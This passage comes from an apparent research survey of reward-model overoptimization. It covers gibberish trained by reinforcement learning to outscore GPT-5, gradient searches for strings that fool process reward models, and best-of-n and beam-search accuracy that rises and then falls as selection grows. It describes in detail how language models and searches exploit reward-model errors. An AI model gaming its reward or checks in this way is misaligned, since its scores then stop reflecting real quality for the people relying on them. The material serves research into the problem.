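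### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with newer reward models. They had a language model answer a question, replaced every token of the answer according to a fixed table, much as in a substitution cipher, and gave the scrambled text to the reward model. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, using the score as its reward, with no penalty for drifting from its original behavior. The language model learned to write whatever scored well after scrambling.

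They built the table in two ways. One run shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other took the ID numbers that one family of models uses for its tokens and looked them up in another family's vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for different tokens. The main target, an eight-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, ranked first on RewardBench 2. They repeated both runs on a related reward model built on Qwen3. They tested each result on 100 new prompts with eight answers per prompt.

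| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Trained gibberish, other family's vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based reward model scored all 800 answers above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three runs, between 93% and 98% of the answers scored above GPT-5's. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a text that repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages scored 43.75.

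On the Bradley–Terry scale, an average lead of 26 points would mean odds of about 260 billion to one that a labeler prefers the gibberish. Labelers presumably never compared texts like these, so the training data don't support this figure. The gibberish led by 16 to 26 points on the Llama-based reward model but only by 7 to 9 on the Qwen-based one. This difference may reflect the scale of the models' scores more than their robustness.

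Zhang and colleagues cut the answers from the run with the other family's vocabulary to beginnings of different lengths and scored each with the Llama-based model. The shortest beginnings scored below zero. Longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values, and the average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it to more than +30. If the reward model had simply rewarded length, the score would have climbed steadily. One possible explanation is that training only scored complete answers, so the beginnings didn't need to score well alone. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on one of the four runs, and the others may not have the same pattern.

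The experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a search can find it reliably. It leaves open whether a free search would end in gibberish rather than readable text, because the scrambling made readable text practically unreachable from the start. GPT-5's answers are also a fairly weak comparison, since GPT-5 wrote them without any feedback from the reward model. A language model trained to raise the same score with readable text might get well above 17, perhaps even above 44. The free search by Christian and colleagues stayed roughly on topic, so the highest-scoring string may not be pure gibberish for every reward model.

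### Why random nonsense scores low

Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both reward models, so text doesn't score high just because it is unlike the training data. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in single tokens, with most scoring low and a few scoring much higher on all ten of their reward models. On the two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 256,000 tokens would score only about four and a half standard deviations above it.

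The typical token may do badly for at least two reasons. First, reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one was rejected, and broken code or garbled formatting probably appeared mostly in the rejected answers. Christian and colleagues interpret the low scores that one model gave code fragments as an effect of training for helpfulness. Second, a reward model starts out as a language model. Most of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, in many cases even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. They suspect that the reward partly reflects the word frequencies the original language model learned, which would lower the scores of random strings because most of their tokens are rare.

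A long random string is also unlikely to score high by chance. Some of its tokens raise the score and others lower it, and over many tokens these effects mostly cancel. Zhang and colleagues tried random strings of 2,048 tokens on the Llama-based model. In groups of eight, the lowest score averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33, which suggests a standard deviation of around 0.7. The average GPT-5 answer is then about thirty standard deviations above the average random string. If the scores were normally distributed, about one random string in 10^200 would reach it.

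A normal curve is unreliable that far into the tail, but even so small a share leaves a vast number of strings, as in the last section's made-up example. There are more than 10^10,400 strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10^10,000 of them would beat GPT-5.

Before any training, answers put through the shuffled vocabulary scored even lower than random tokens. They averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, and only about 1% beat GPT-5. Unlike random tokens, scrambled English repeats some tokens often, because every "the" becomes the same odd token. The reward model may penalize this repetition. But the trained gibberish is also highly repetitive and scores +43.78, so the score must depend on which tokens recur and how they are arranged.

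### When a search finds little

The same search method can succeed against one reward model and fail against another. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a partial solution, usually in mathematics. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used gradients to search for a single string of tokens that would raise the average score when added to each solution. Scores range from 0 to 1.

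On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the flawed solutions had an average score of 0.237. Adding one token raised the average to 0.289, fifty tokens raised it to 0.576, and a hundred raised it to 0.954. The same hundred tokens also raised the average for eight solutions to the following year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings consisted largely of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", without any mathematical argument for them to connect.

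Tiwari and colleagues also altered the strings slightly and scored the variants. By their measure, the high-scoring region around the hundred-token string was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. The search had therefore found a string with many close variants that the reward model also overrates, which fits the idea that high-scoring nonsense is plentiful but hard to reach by sampling.

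They did the same with a larger Skywork model, with seven billion parameters, and raised the score only from 0.287 to 0.352. On a Qwen model of the same size, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with a hundred tokens. The researchers write that this model resists the optimization entirely. They attribute this to the model scoring a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so that raising one step's score can push another's below it.

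"Resists" is too strong, however. If adding a hundred tokens leaves the score lower than adding none, the search has failed to find even tokens that don't lower the score. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Without any added tokens, the Qwen model's average was 0.658 for one year's problems and 0.287 for the next, a bigger difference than any the search produced. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model on the same reward model's scores, the reward rose to 1.0, so there were high-scoring texts that the token search had missed.

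The same caution applies to Starling. Kwa and colleagues say they did not search the whole space and so can't rule out much higher scores. They wanted to learn about the tail of the reward distribution, and their search ran for only eight hours on one processor. The reinforcement learning by Zhang and colleagues scored 80,000 answers in a single pass through the training prompts, and what the language model learned from one prompt carried over to the others. A token search on a single string doesn't benefit from other prompts in this way. It also keeps only changes that raise the score immediately, so it can stop at a text that no single swap improves, even if changing ten tokens together would add many points.

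String length may also have mattered. Starling's best string had 133 tokens, and in the test with shortened gibberish, even the first 256 tokens, the shortest length tested, scored below zero on average. But the string that fooled the small Skywork model had only a hundred tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. Starling may be harder to fool. Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with Starling, with ambiguous results. The scores leaned slightly toward high values, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

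The search did find a near-random string that scored 2.6 points higher than a typical text from the comparison group. If Starling's scores can be read on the Bradley–Terry scale, that lead corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that a labeler would prefer the string. The comparison texts also started with random tokens and were probably a bit odd, but they were written by a chat model.

### Gradient or missing constraint

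A search doesn't need gradients to produce gibberish. Three of these studies used gradients, which can point toward tokens that exploit quirks of the network and that no writer would try. Zhang and colleagues used only the reward model's scores, without access to its gradients or internal workings, and their search produced the most extreme gibberish of all.

Using a reward model's gradient isn't sufficient to produce gibberish if the base model keeps control of most of the text. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, describe a method called GGRO. The base model writes normally until it becomes uncertain, meaning that its next-token probabilities are spread over many tokens. GGRO then uses the reward model's gradient to choose a single token, and the base model continues from it until the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this a few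 times to produce alternative passages, scores them, keeps the best one and moves on. In tests at several settings, between 3% and 16% of the tokens were chosen using the gradient.

Lin and Zhang's experiment is closely comparable to the gibberish experiment because it used the same Llama-based reward model, which gave gibberish a score of +43.78, and the same Llama 3.1 chat model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to produce the gibberish. This time, the gradient didn't turn the answers into nonsense. With GGRO, the chat model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 44.1% to 54.0%. Best-of-64 reached 52.5%. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and let the base model supply all the alternatives, accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 54.0% with the gradient in the same comparison.

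Lin and Zhang also tried SEA, an earlier method that gives gradients much more freedom. It uses them to adjust the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished answer, samples new tokens from the adjusted probabilities and then uses the base model to clean up the text. They report that adjusting the probabilities directly often produces incoherent text, and that the clean-up limits the answers to what the base model could have written. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 10. The chat model alone averaged 8.03, GGRO 8.75 and SEA 7.34. With a smaller pair of models, SEA also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 30.7%, although with the larger pair it raised accuracy to 49.9%.

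| | Base model writes most of the text | Nothing ties the text to ordinary writing |
|---|---|---|
| Search uses gradients | Lin and Zhang: accuracy on multiple-choice questions rises | Christian and colleagues: ungrammatical but on topic; Kwa and colleagues: close to random tokens; Tiwari and colleagues: strings of connecting words |
| Search uses scores only | Best-of-n with a small n: readable answers | Zhang and colleagues: gibberish that outscores GPT-5 |

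Readability differs much more between the columns than between the rows, which suggests that the missing constraint is responsible. SEA falls between the columns because gradients can alter every token, but the base model then repairs the result. Before searching for real tokens, Tiwari and colleagues tried a vector that did not have to correspond to any token. A single such vector raised the small Skywork model's score substantially, whereas a single real token barely changed it. Requiring the input to consist of tokens is therefore also a constraint, and removing it made the model easier to exploit.

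However, the studies in the two columns also differ in how hard they searched. GGRO tries at most eight alternatives per passage. Lin and Zhang report that it resists reward hacking, because its accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of alternatives to eight, while best-of-n lost accuracy as n approached 48. Over the same range, GGRO's reward rose moderately and then leveled off, while the reward of best-of-n kept climbing. So GGRO may have avoided the reward model's errors only by not raising the score very much. Lin and Zhang suggest much the same, crediting the small number of candidates with keeping the search away from extreme scores. They also didn't measure fluency or KL divergence, so we don't know how close GGRO stays to the base model. A token that the gradient picks can be very improbable even if everything after it is fluent. In one test, they drew this token at random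 from the gradient's suggestions instead of taking the top one, and incoherent tokens became frequent.

A cleaner test would run the same search on the same reward model for the same number of steps, with and without a penalty for improbable text. None of these five studies did this, but the Starling figures give an idea of how strong the penalty would have to be. Suppose the search maximized

score + λ × log-probability under the base model

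where λ sets how many points each nat is worth. An ordinary text of 133 tokens, at 2.3 nats per token, has a log-probability of about −306. The winning string is about 1,034 nats less probable and scores 2.6 points more. Any λ above 0.0025 would therefore put the ordinary text ahead. Almost no pressure toward fluency would have been enough to rule out that string.

A penalty this light would do little against smaller defects. At λ = 0.0025, a single token with a probability of one in 128,000 lowers the score by only 0.03 points, so the search would keep it if it raised the reward by more than that. The trained gibberish might also be harder to exclude than Starling's string, because it leads by far more points and repeats itself, which usually makes text easier for a language model to predict. Zhang and colleagues don't report its probability.

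Limiting the candidates to readable text ensures a readable winner but not a sensible one. Christian and colleagues also had their ten reward models score more than seven thousand names of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia as answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Five of the models gave "Unconditional love" the top score, and one of the others gave it to "Sports bra".

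## Experiments with best-of-n at growing budgets

Best-of-n avoids strings like those in the last section because it samples from the base model, but it can still pick a readable answer that the reward model overrates. To measure how much this matters, researchers have raised n as high as 60,000 samples per prompt and judged the winners by a standard other than the score used to select them. As n grows, quality by that standard usually rises at first and then falls.

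### Early sweeps

Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the first such tests, drawing up to 2,048 summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer. They selected the best summaries using three of their reward models and also ROUGE, an older metric that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. The summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward models, at a much lower level of human approval, and then got worse much faster. Even on pairs of summaries from the original summarizer, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences only about 57% of the time.

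The two main reward models also had an advantage because labelers had already judged some of the summaries that heavy selection turns up. The models' training comparisons included summaries that best-of-n had picked using an earlier reward model, with n as high as 512.

Mathematics makes true quality easier to measure, because a program can check the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They trained one language model to write solutions and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, a verifier, to serve as the reward model by estimating the probability that a solution is correct. With six-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined. The researchers suggested that a larger search is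 more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

Calling these solutions "adversarial" is slightly misleading, because the model that wrote them had no information about the verifier. It made ordinary mistakes, and selection picked the ones the verifier happened to overrate.

The decline can't come from a shortage of correct solutions, since drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model that is right one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct answer in fifty samples. Cobbe and colleagues also found that with 3,200 samples, letting roughly the top 30 solutions vote on the answer worked best. So plenty of correct solutions probably still ranked just below the top, even where the highest-scoring solution had become less reliable.

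### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better, and trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons. In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the candidate answers, the proxy picked the winner, and the gold model scored it.

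The researchers set the average gold score of an unselected answer to zero. They found that the average gold score of the winners follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The αd term is the gain from selection, and the βd² term is the loss, which is small at first but eventually dominates.

We can expect a gain roughly proportional to d if scores are normally distributed. The best of n samples then lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and KL is close to log n − 1 for large n, so the best score grows roughly in proportion to √KL. The βd² term has no such derivation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data.

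To find the peak, take the slope of R with respect to d and set it to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL.

Suppose quality peaks at n = 100, which corresponds to 3.6 nats. The formula then predicts that best-of-10,000 still has about 74% of the maximum gain, and that the gain doesn't fall to zero until 14.5 nats, or about five million samples. Quality falls slowly because each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

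The same arithmetic makes the best n very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Halving β doubles the d at which quality peaks, which in this example moves the peak from a hundred samples to five million. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, so larger reward models allow much more selection before quality falls. Using a larger language model didn't help in the same way. Answers from a six-billion-parameter model started out better and gained less from selection, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL. However, the comparison covered only two sizes of language model.

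Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. However, the proxy's own scores kept climbing and came out higher than their fits predicted.

The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large n. It predicts that the gold score falls without limit, but there are only finitely many strings within the length limit for a given prompt, so the score can't fall below that of the worst one. The formula also doesn't measure whether the text is readable. If best-of-n started selecting gibberish at some enormous n, gold scores might drop suddenly, and a smooth curve fitted below 10 nats wouldn't predict the drop.

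### Why quality falls when the samples are ordinary

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes outside the range where the proxy was reliable. The proxy was trained on samples from the same language model that supplies the candidates, but the winners at large n are rare among such samples. The 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 answers, of which about 1,800 would be in the top hundredth by proxy score. Only about three would be in the top 1/60,000, where a typical winner of best-of-60,000 comes from. The proxy therefore had very little data on how good such answers are, even though the base model can write them. If the proxy has learned that longer is always better, for example, more and more of the winners will be too long as n grows.

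Gao and colleagues argue mostly by ruling out independent, normally distributed errors, which would not have made the gold score fall. They acknowledge that the errors might have a different distribution, and they did not check whether the winning answers were unlike the training data.

Quality can also fall when none of the text is unfamiliar. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It shows that best-of-n can do worse at large n if scores are normally distributed and vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones.

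Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Selection helps at first, since 66% of the top quarter by score are correct. But the share falls to 41% in the top hundredth and 17% in the top thousandth, because the wider spread of incorrect answers puts more of them at the very top despite their lower average. This happens even though both distributions are light-tailed, and it doesn't require any answer to be outside the reward model's training data.

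This mechanism and extremal Goodhart can operate together. A reward model's errors probably vary most on answers that were rare in its training data, which would widen the spread of scores for incorrect answers. A rise and fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to collect human labels for the overrated answers that best-of-n selected, retrain the reward model on them and measure how far the peak in accuracy moved.

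### Noise in the labels

The proxies in Gao's experiments learned from perfectly consistent labels, whereas human labelers often disagree. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator, *AlpacaFarm*, in which language models such as GPT-4 stand in for human annotators. To imitate human inconsistency, they used thirteen differently prompted annotators and randomly reversed 25% of the resulting preferences. They found that label noise caused most of the overoptimization in their simulator. Of the noise levels they tested, 25% was the lowest that produced it.

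Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that, in the simulator with this much noise, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16, which would be a very early peak. But Dubois and colleagues used n = 1,024 by default in their own experiments, which suggests that the decline was not dramatic.

Random reversals make each label less informative, but they don't change which answer most labels favor, so with unlimited data a reward model could still learn the right ranking. If one answer is clearly better, a hundred clean labels favor it by 100 to 0, while a hundred noisy ones favor it by about 75 to 25. That halves the margin, and as a rule of thumb it takes four times as many labels to compensate. The simulator's 10,000 comparisons would then be worth about 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained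 on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but one would expect an early peak with so little usable data.

Gao found a decline even with consistent labels, so noise isn't necessary for one. But noise can move the peak from thousands of samples to a number small enough that developers might use it.

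### Newer models

The problem persists with newer language models and reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter chat model, and used OASST, an open reward model, to select among them. They took questions from GSM8K and two harder collections, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Problems | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
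|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy fell by about a tenth on the easiest problems, by about a quarter on MATH-500 and by nine tenths on BIG-Bench Hard. On harder problems, more of the samples are wrong, so there are more that the reward model can overrate. If one answer in ten is correct, a batch of 512 contains about 51 correct answers and 461 incorrect ones, and best-of-n picks a wrong answer if the reward model scores even one of the 461 above all the correct ones.

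The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard probably has another cause. Many of its questions are multiple choice, and even random guessing should do better than 1.7% on those. Perhaps many of the winners did not state their answer in the required form, so the checking program marked them wrong. Yu and colleagues report that the reward model gave higher scores to long answers that ignored the formatting instructions.

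On GSM8K, they also tried two newer Skywork reward models, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. With both, accuracy rose and then fell as the budget grew, and OASST did better than either. Lin and Zhang also tested a Skywork reward model, with eight billion parameters, and best-of-n lost accuracy there too.

Even smaller budgets can cause trouble when most candidates are poor. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reports a small experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, in which best-of-n returned texts below a minimum standard more than twice as often at n = 32 as at n = 1. Reward models trained on comparisons learn which of two texts is better, but not whether either is good enough.

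| Experiment | What selects the winner | Largest n | Where quality starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | ROUGE or a reward model for summaries | 2,048 | Earlier for ROUGE than for the reward models |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Six-billion-parameter verifier | 3,200, with voting | After 400 |
| Gao and colleagues | Proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters | 60,000 | Depends on the proxy |
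| Dubois and colleagues | Reward model trained on noisy labels | 1,024 | After 16, according to Ichihara and colleagues |
| Lin and Zhang | Eight-billion-parameter Skywork model | 64 | By 48 |
| Yu and colleagues | OASST | 512 | Before 512 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that reward model errors start to dominate between 64 and 256 samples. The measured peaks span a wider range of n, but they are closer together when measured by d in Gao's formula. A peak at 16 samples corresponds to d = 1.35, and a peak at 400 to d = 2.23. If the formula applied to both cases, a 65% increase in the ratio of α to β would move the peak from one to the other. The peak depends so much on the reward model and the difficulty of the prompts that no single n is safe in general.

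### What the winners look like

Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters. The answer at n = 1, where there is no selection, is the least coherent. It rambles about mussels and includes the question "will it hurt my eyes?" At n = 10 the answer is "A sponge", which is correct. At n = 30 it is a vague sentence about stirring liquids, and from n = 100 to n = 1,000 it is a description of a tornado. At n = 3,000 and n = 10,000 the answer is a bore hole. At n = 30,000 it begins "A pothole is a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity".

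The proxy score rises from −0.19 to 0.95 as n grows. Selection removes the rambling almost immediately, then replaces the right answer with confident, readable, wrong ones. Even the gold model scores the wrong answer, a pothole, slightly above the right one, a sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48. The gold scores therefore miss some failures, and people might judge the winners at large n more harshly than Gao's curves suggest. One riddle can't show how common such failures are, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the average trend closely.

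The errors in mathematics are similar. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Of a hundred solutions, the one that Cobbe's six-billion-parameter verifier ranked highest gives Brad the whole 100 dollars and Jeff another 400. The text is fluent and the multiplication is correct, but the solution hands out more money than there is. In a problem about the total weight of a girl's schoolbooks, the same generator and verifier produced a solution that leaves out two books and adds up the rest correctly.

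Yu and colleagues give a longer example. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One answer has four numbered steps with algebra, but it takes half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and gets 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it at or near the top of 1,000 answers. For another problem, the same reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000.

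Verbosity is thus part of the problem, as expected when reward models overvalue length. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. But best-of-n can only choose answers of lengths that the base model already produces. The winning answers to the riddle are all one sentence long, except for the two-word answer about a sponge, and the longest answer, about mussels, was not selected.

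These winners show little repetition. The tornado is "a swirling cloud of swirling air", which is clumsy, but none gets stuck in a loop. However, these examples are hand-picked, and a proper study would measure length, repetition and fluency in all winners at each n.

### How far the experiments are from gibberish

None of the winners described here is gibberish, and none of these researchers blame gibberish for a decline in quality. But they didn't look for it, which makes the evidence weaker. A program that checks mathematical answers marks nonsense and plausible mistakes alike as wrong, so a few nonsensical winners could go unnoticed in the accuracy figures. A gold reward model could also give gibberish a high score, as other reward models have done.

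The estimates from the theory section suggest that these experiments drew too few samples to be likely to turn up gibberish. The largest budget was Gao's 60,000 samples. That is close to the 69,000 needed for an even chance of drawing the made-up answer with one high-scoring stray token, but that answer would still be readable. An even chance of drawing the version with three stray tokens would take about ten million times as many samples as Gao and colleagues drew.

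Best-of-n would need about 3 × 10^27 samples for an even chance of drawing high-scoring gibberish made of twenty stray tokens, even under the more pessimistic of the earlier estimates, which assumes that one stray token makes the next far more likely. At a billion samples per second, that would take about 100 billion years.

Those figures rest on guesses about the base model and the reward model, and a worse base model would produce junk far more often. The mussels answer shows that Gao's small model sometimes lost coherence even without selection. But the guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10^22 for best-of-60,000 to have an even chance of returning pure gibberish.

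Stiennon et al. and Cobbe et al. made strange text even rarer by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 then becomes roughly a hundred times less likely. This applies at every position, so a string of twenty such tokens becomes about 10^40 times less likely.

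## Search that selects at every step

The experiments in the last section selected among finished responses. A developer can also score the partial text after every step and continue only from the best versions. For the same amount of generated text, this can move the output much further from the base model than selecting among finished responses does. For example, choosing among four candidates at each of twenty steps can move it about as far as choosing among nearly a million whole responses.

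### Beams and trees

The simplest version extends one partial solution at a time. The base model writes K candidates for the first step, which in mathematics is usually a line or a sentence of the solution. A process reward model scores them, the program keeps the best one, and the base model writes K candidates for the next step.

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, so that one misjudged step does less harm. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the base model first writes N opening steps. The program keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and the base model writes M continuations of each, for N in total. With N = 16 and M = 4, the program keeps four partial solutions in each round. This repeats until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.

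The score of a partial solution should reflect the chance that the base model will get from there to the right answer. To train a process reward model to predict this chance, Snell and colleagues had the base model complete solutions from each intermediate step and estimated how often it succeeded. They had first trained one on a public set of human labels for individual steps, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, while their own came from PaLM 2.

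Lookahead search is meant to make these scores more accurate. Before judging a step, the program has the base model write up to k more steps, then judges the step by the score at the end of that continuation. Snell and colleagues regard this as a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that explore many branches of a tree of partial solutions. Their version leaves out the random exploration.

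### Why small selections multiply

By the np bound, choosing the best of K candidates makes no step more than K times as likely as it was, given the steps before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities, so over T steps it can rise by a factor of up to

K × K × … × K = K^T

The base model could write K first steps, K continuations of each, and so on for T steps, forming a tree of K^T complete responses. Step-level search returns one of these responses without generating most of the others. Lookahead changes the scores but not the size of the tree, so the same limit applies.

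With K = 4 and T = 20, the factor is 4^20, or about 10^12. The KL divergence adds up over the steps as well:

KL ≤ 20 × (log 4 − 3/4) = 20 × 0.636 = 12.7 nats

The base model writes 80 steps for this search, the same amount of text as four whole responses. With that much text, best-of-4 moves at most 0.64 nats from the base model. Reaching 12.7 nats by choosing among whole responses would take about 914,000 of them.

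Small changes in probability at each step can compound into a large change over a whole response, which can be useful as well as dangerous. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) considers a target distribution that puts more weight on good responses than the base model does. A response of H steps can be 2^H times as likely under the target, even if no single step is more than twice as likely. A program that accepts or rejects whole responses may then need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length. If it has exact scores for partial responses, it can work step by step, and its running time grows only about in proportion to length.

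*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result in a toy model, where a response is a string of independent symbols and its reward is the average of the symbols' rewards. The rewards of long strings cluster around the mean, so the number of samples needed to find a string well above the mean grows exponentially with length. Selecting each symbol separately avoids this problem.

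For example, suppose that each symbol is equally likely to be good or bad. About one in 3.5 million strings of 100 symbols will have at least 75 good ones, and about one in 2.4 trillion strings of 200 symbols will have at least 150. But if the program draws two candidates for every symbol and keeps the better one, three quarters of the symbols will be good on average, whatever the length.

According to the paper, a language model's tokens are not independent, and real rewards almost certainly don't add up in this way. The quality of a proof or an essay depends on how its parts fit together, which a program that scores one symbol at a time can't take into account.

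The size of the unit therefore matters as much as the number of candidates. The table compares three ways of using four candidates to write a 400-token response in twenty steps. In each case the base model writes 1,600 tokens.

| Unit of selection | Number of selections | Largest rise in a string's probability | KL from the base model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 | 4-fold | 0.64 nats |
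| Step of 20 tokens | 20 | 10^12-fold | 12.7 nats |
| Single token | 400 | 10^241-fold | 255 nats |

### What a few candidates per step rule out

The search spreads its selection over the whole response and can't concentrate it on one place. This matters for an answer ending in three high-scoring stray tokens, which has a probability of 10^−12 by the earlier estimate. The K^T bound doesn't rule this answer out, because 10^−12 multiplied by the bound's factor of 10^12 is 1. But all three stray tokens fall in the last step, for which the program draws only four candidates, so the chance that one of the four ends in such a triple is at most about 4 × 10^−12.

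Pure gibberish is very unlikely for the same reason. The program compares only 80 steps in total. Under the more pessimistic of the earlier assumptions about stray tokens, roughly one search in 650,000 would include a 20-token step made entirely of them. That step would then have to outscore three ordinary ones to be selected.

However, these limits depend on the text so far. Once the program accepts a slightly odd step, the base model continues from it, and further odd steps may become quite likely. A bias that is harmless in a single step can also build up over twenty steps.

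Suppose that one step in ten is filler that restates the previous line, and that the process reward model slightly overrates filler because a restatement is never wrong. Ordinary sampling gives an average of two filler steps in a twenty-step solution. If the program picks filler whenever it is among the candidates, choosing among four candidates per step gives about seven filler steps, and choosing among sixteen gives about sixteen. Choosing among sixteen whole solutions adds much less filler. Even always picking the solution with the most filler would give fewer than five such steps on average. When the program chooses at every step, each line reads normally and is correct, but the solution makes little progress.

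Such a search should therefore produce text that is fine line by line but fails as a whole. It would probably have pruned the trained gibberish described earlier, because the beginnings of that text scored poorly.

This protection weakens with shorter steps and more candidates. If a step is one token, a token with a probability of one in 128,000 has an even chance of appearing at least once in about 89,000 samples. If the program tries the entire vocabulary at every position, the base model's probabilities no longer matter. This is unrestricted search, done from left to right instead of by swapping tokens in a finished text. No sharp boundary separates it from a search with four candidates per sentence.

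### Beam search against best-of-n

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse.

They attribute the decline to the search exploiting the process reward model, and the failures they describe resemble the filler example. Some solutions end in repetitive steps that add almost no information, and others are only one or two steps long. They scored a finished solution by its last step alone, which may have made the repetition worse, because the score of a harmless closing line then counted as the score of the whole solution. They don't report how common such solutions were.

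In this comparison, unlike in most of the earlier experiments, best-of-n was partly protected against overrated solutions. For both methods, Snell and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. One overrated solution among 256 independent ones has little effect on that total. In beam search, many of the final solutions share the same early steps, including any mistakes in them, so adding up scores probably helps less.

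The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared beam search with best-of-n at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n didn't. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

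Their explanation is that on easy problems the process reward model is already mostly right, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder problems the base model rarely finds the right answer unaided, so the reward model's guidance does more good than harm. This fits a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured, peaking at a different point for each level of difficulty.

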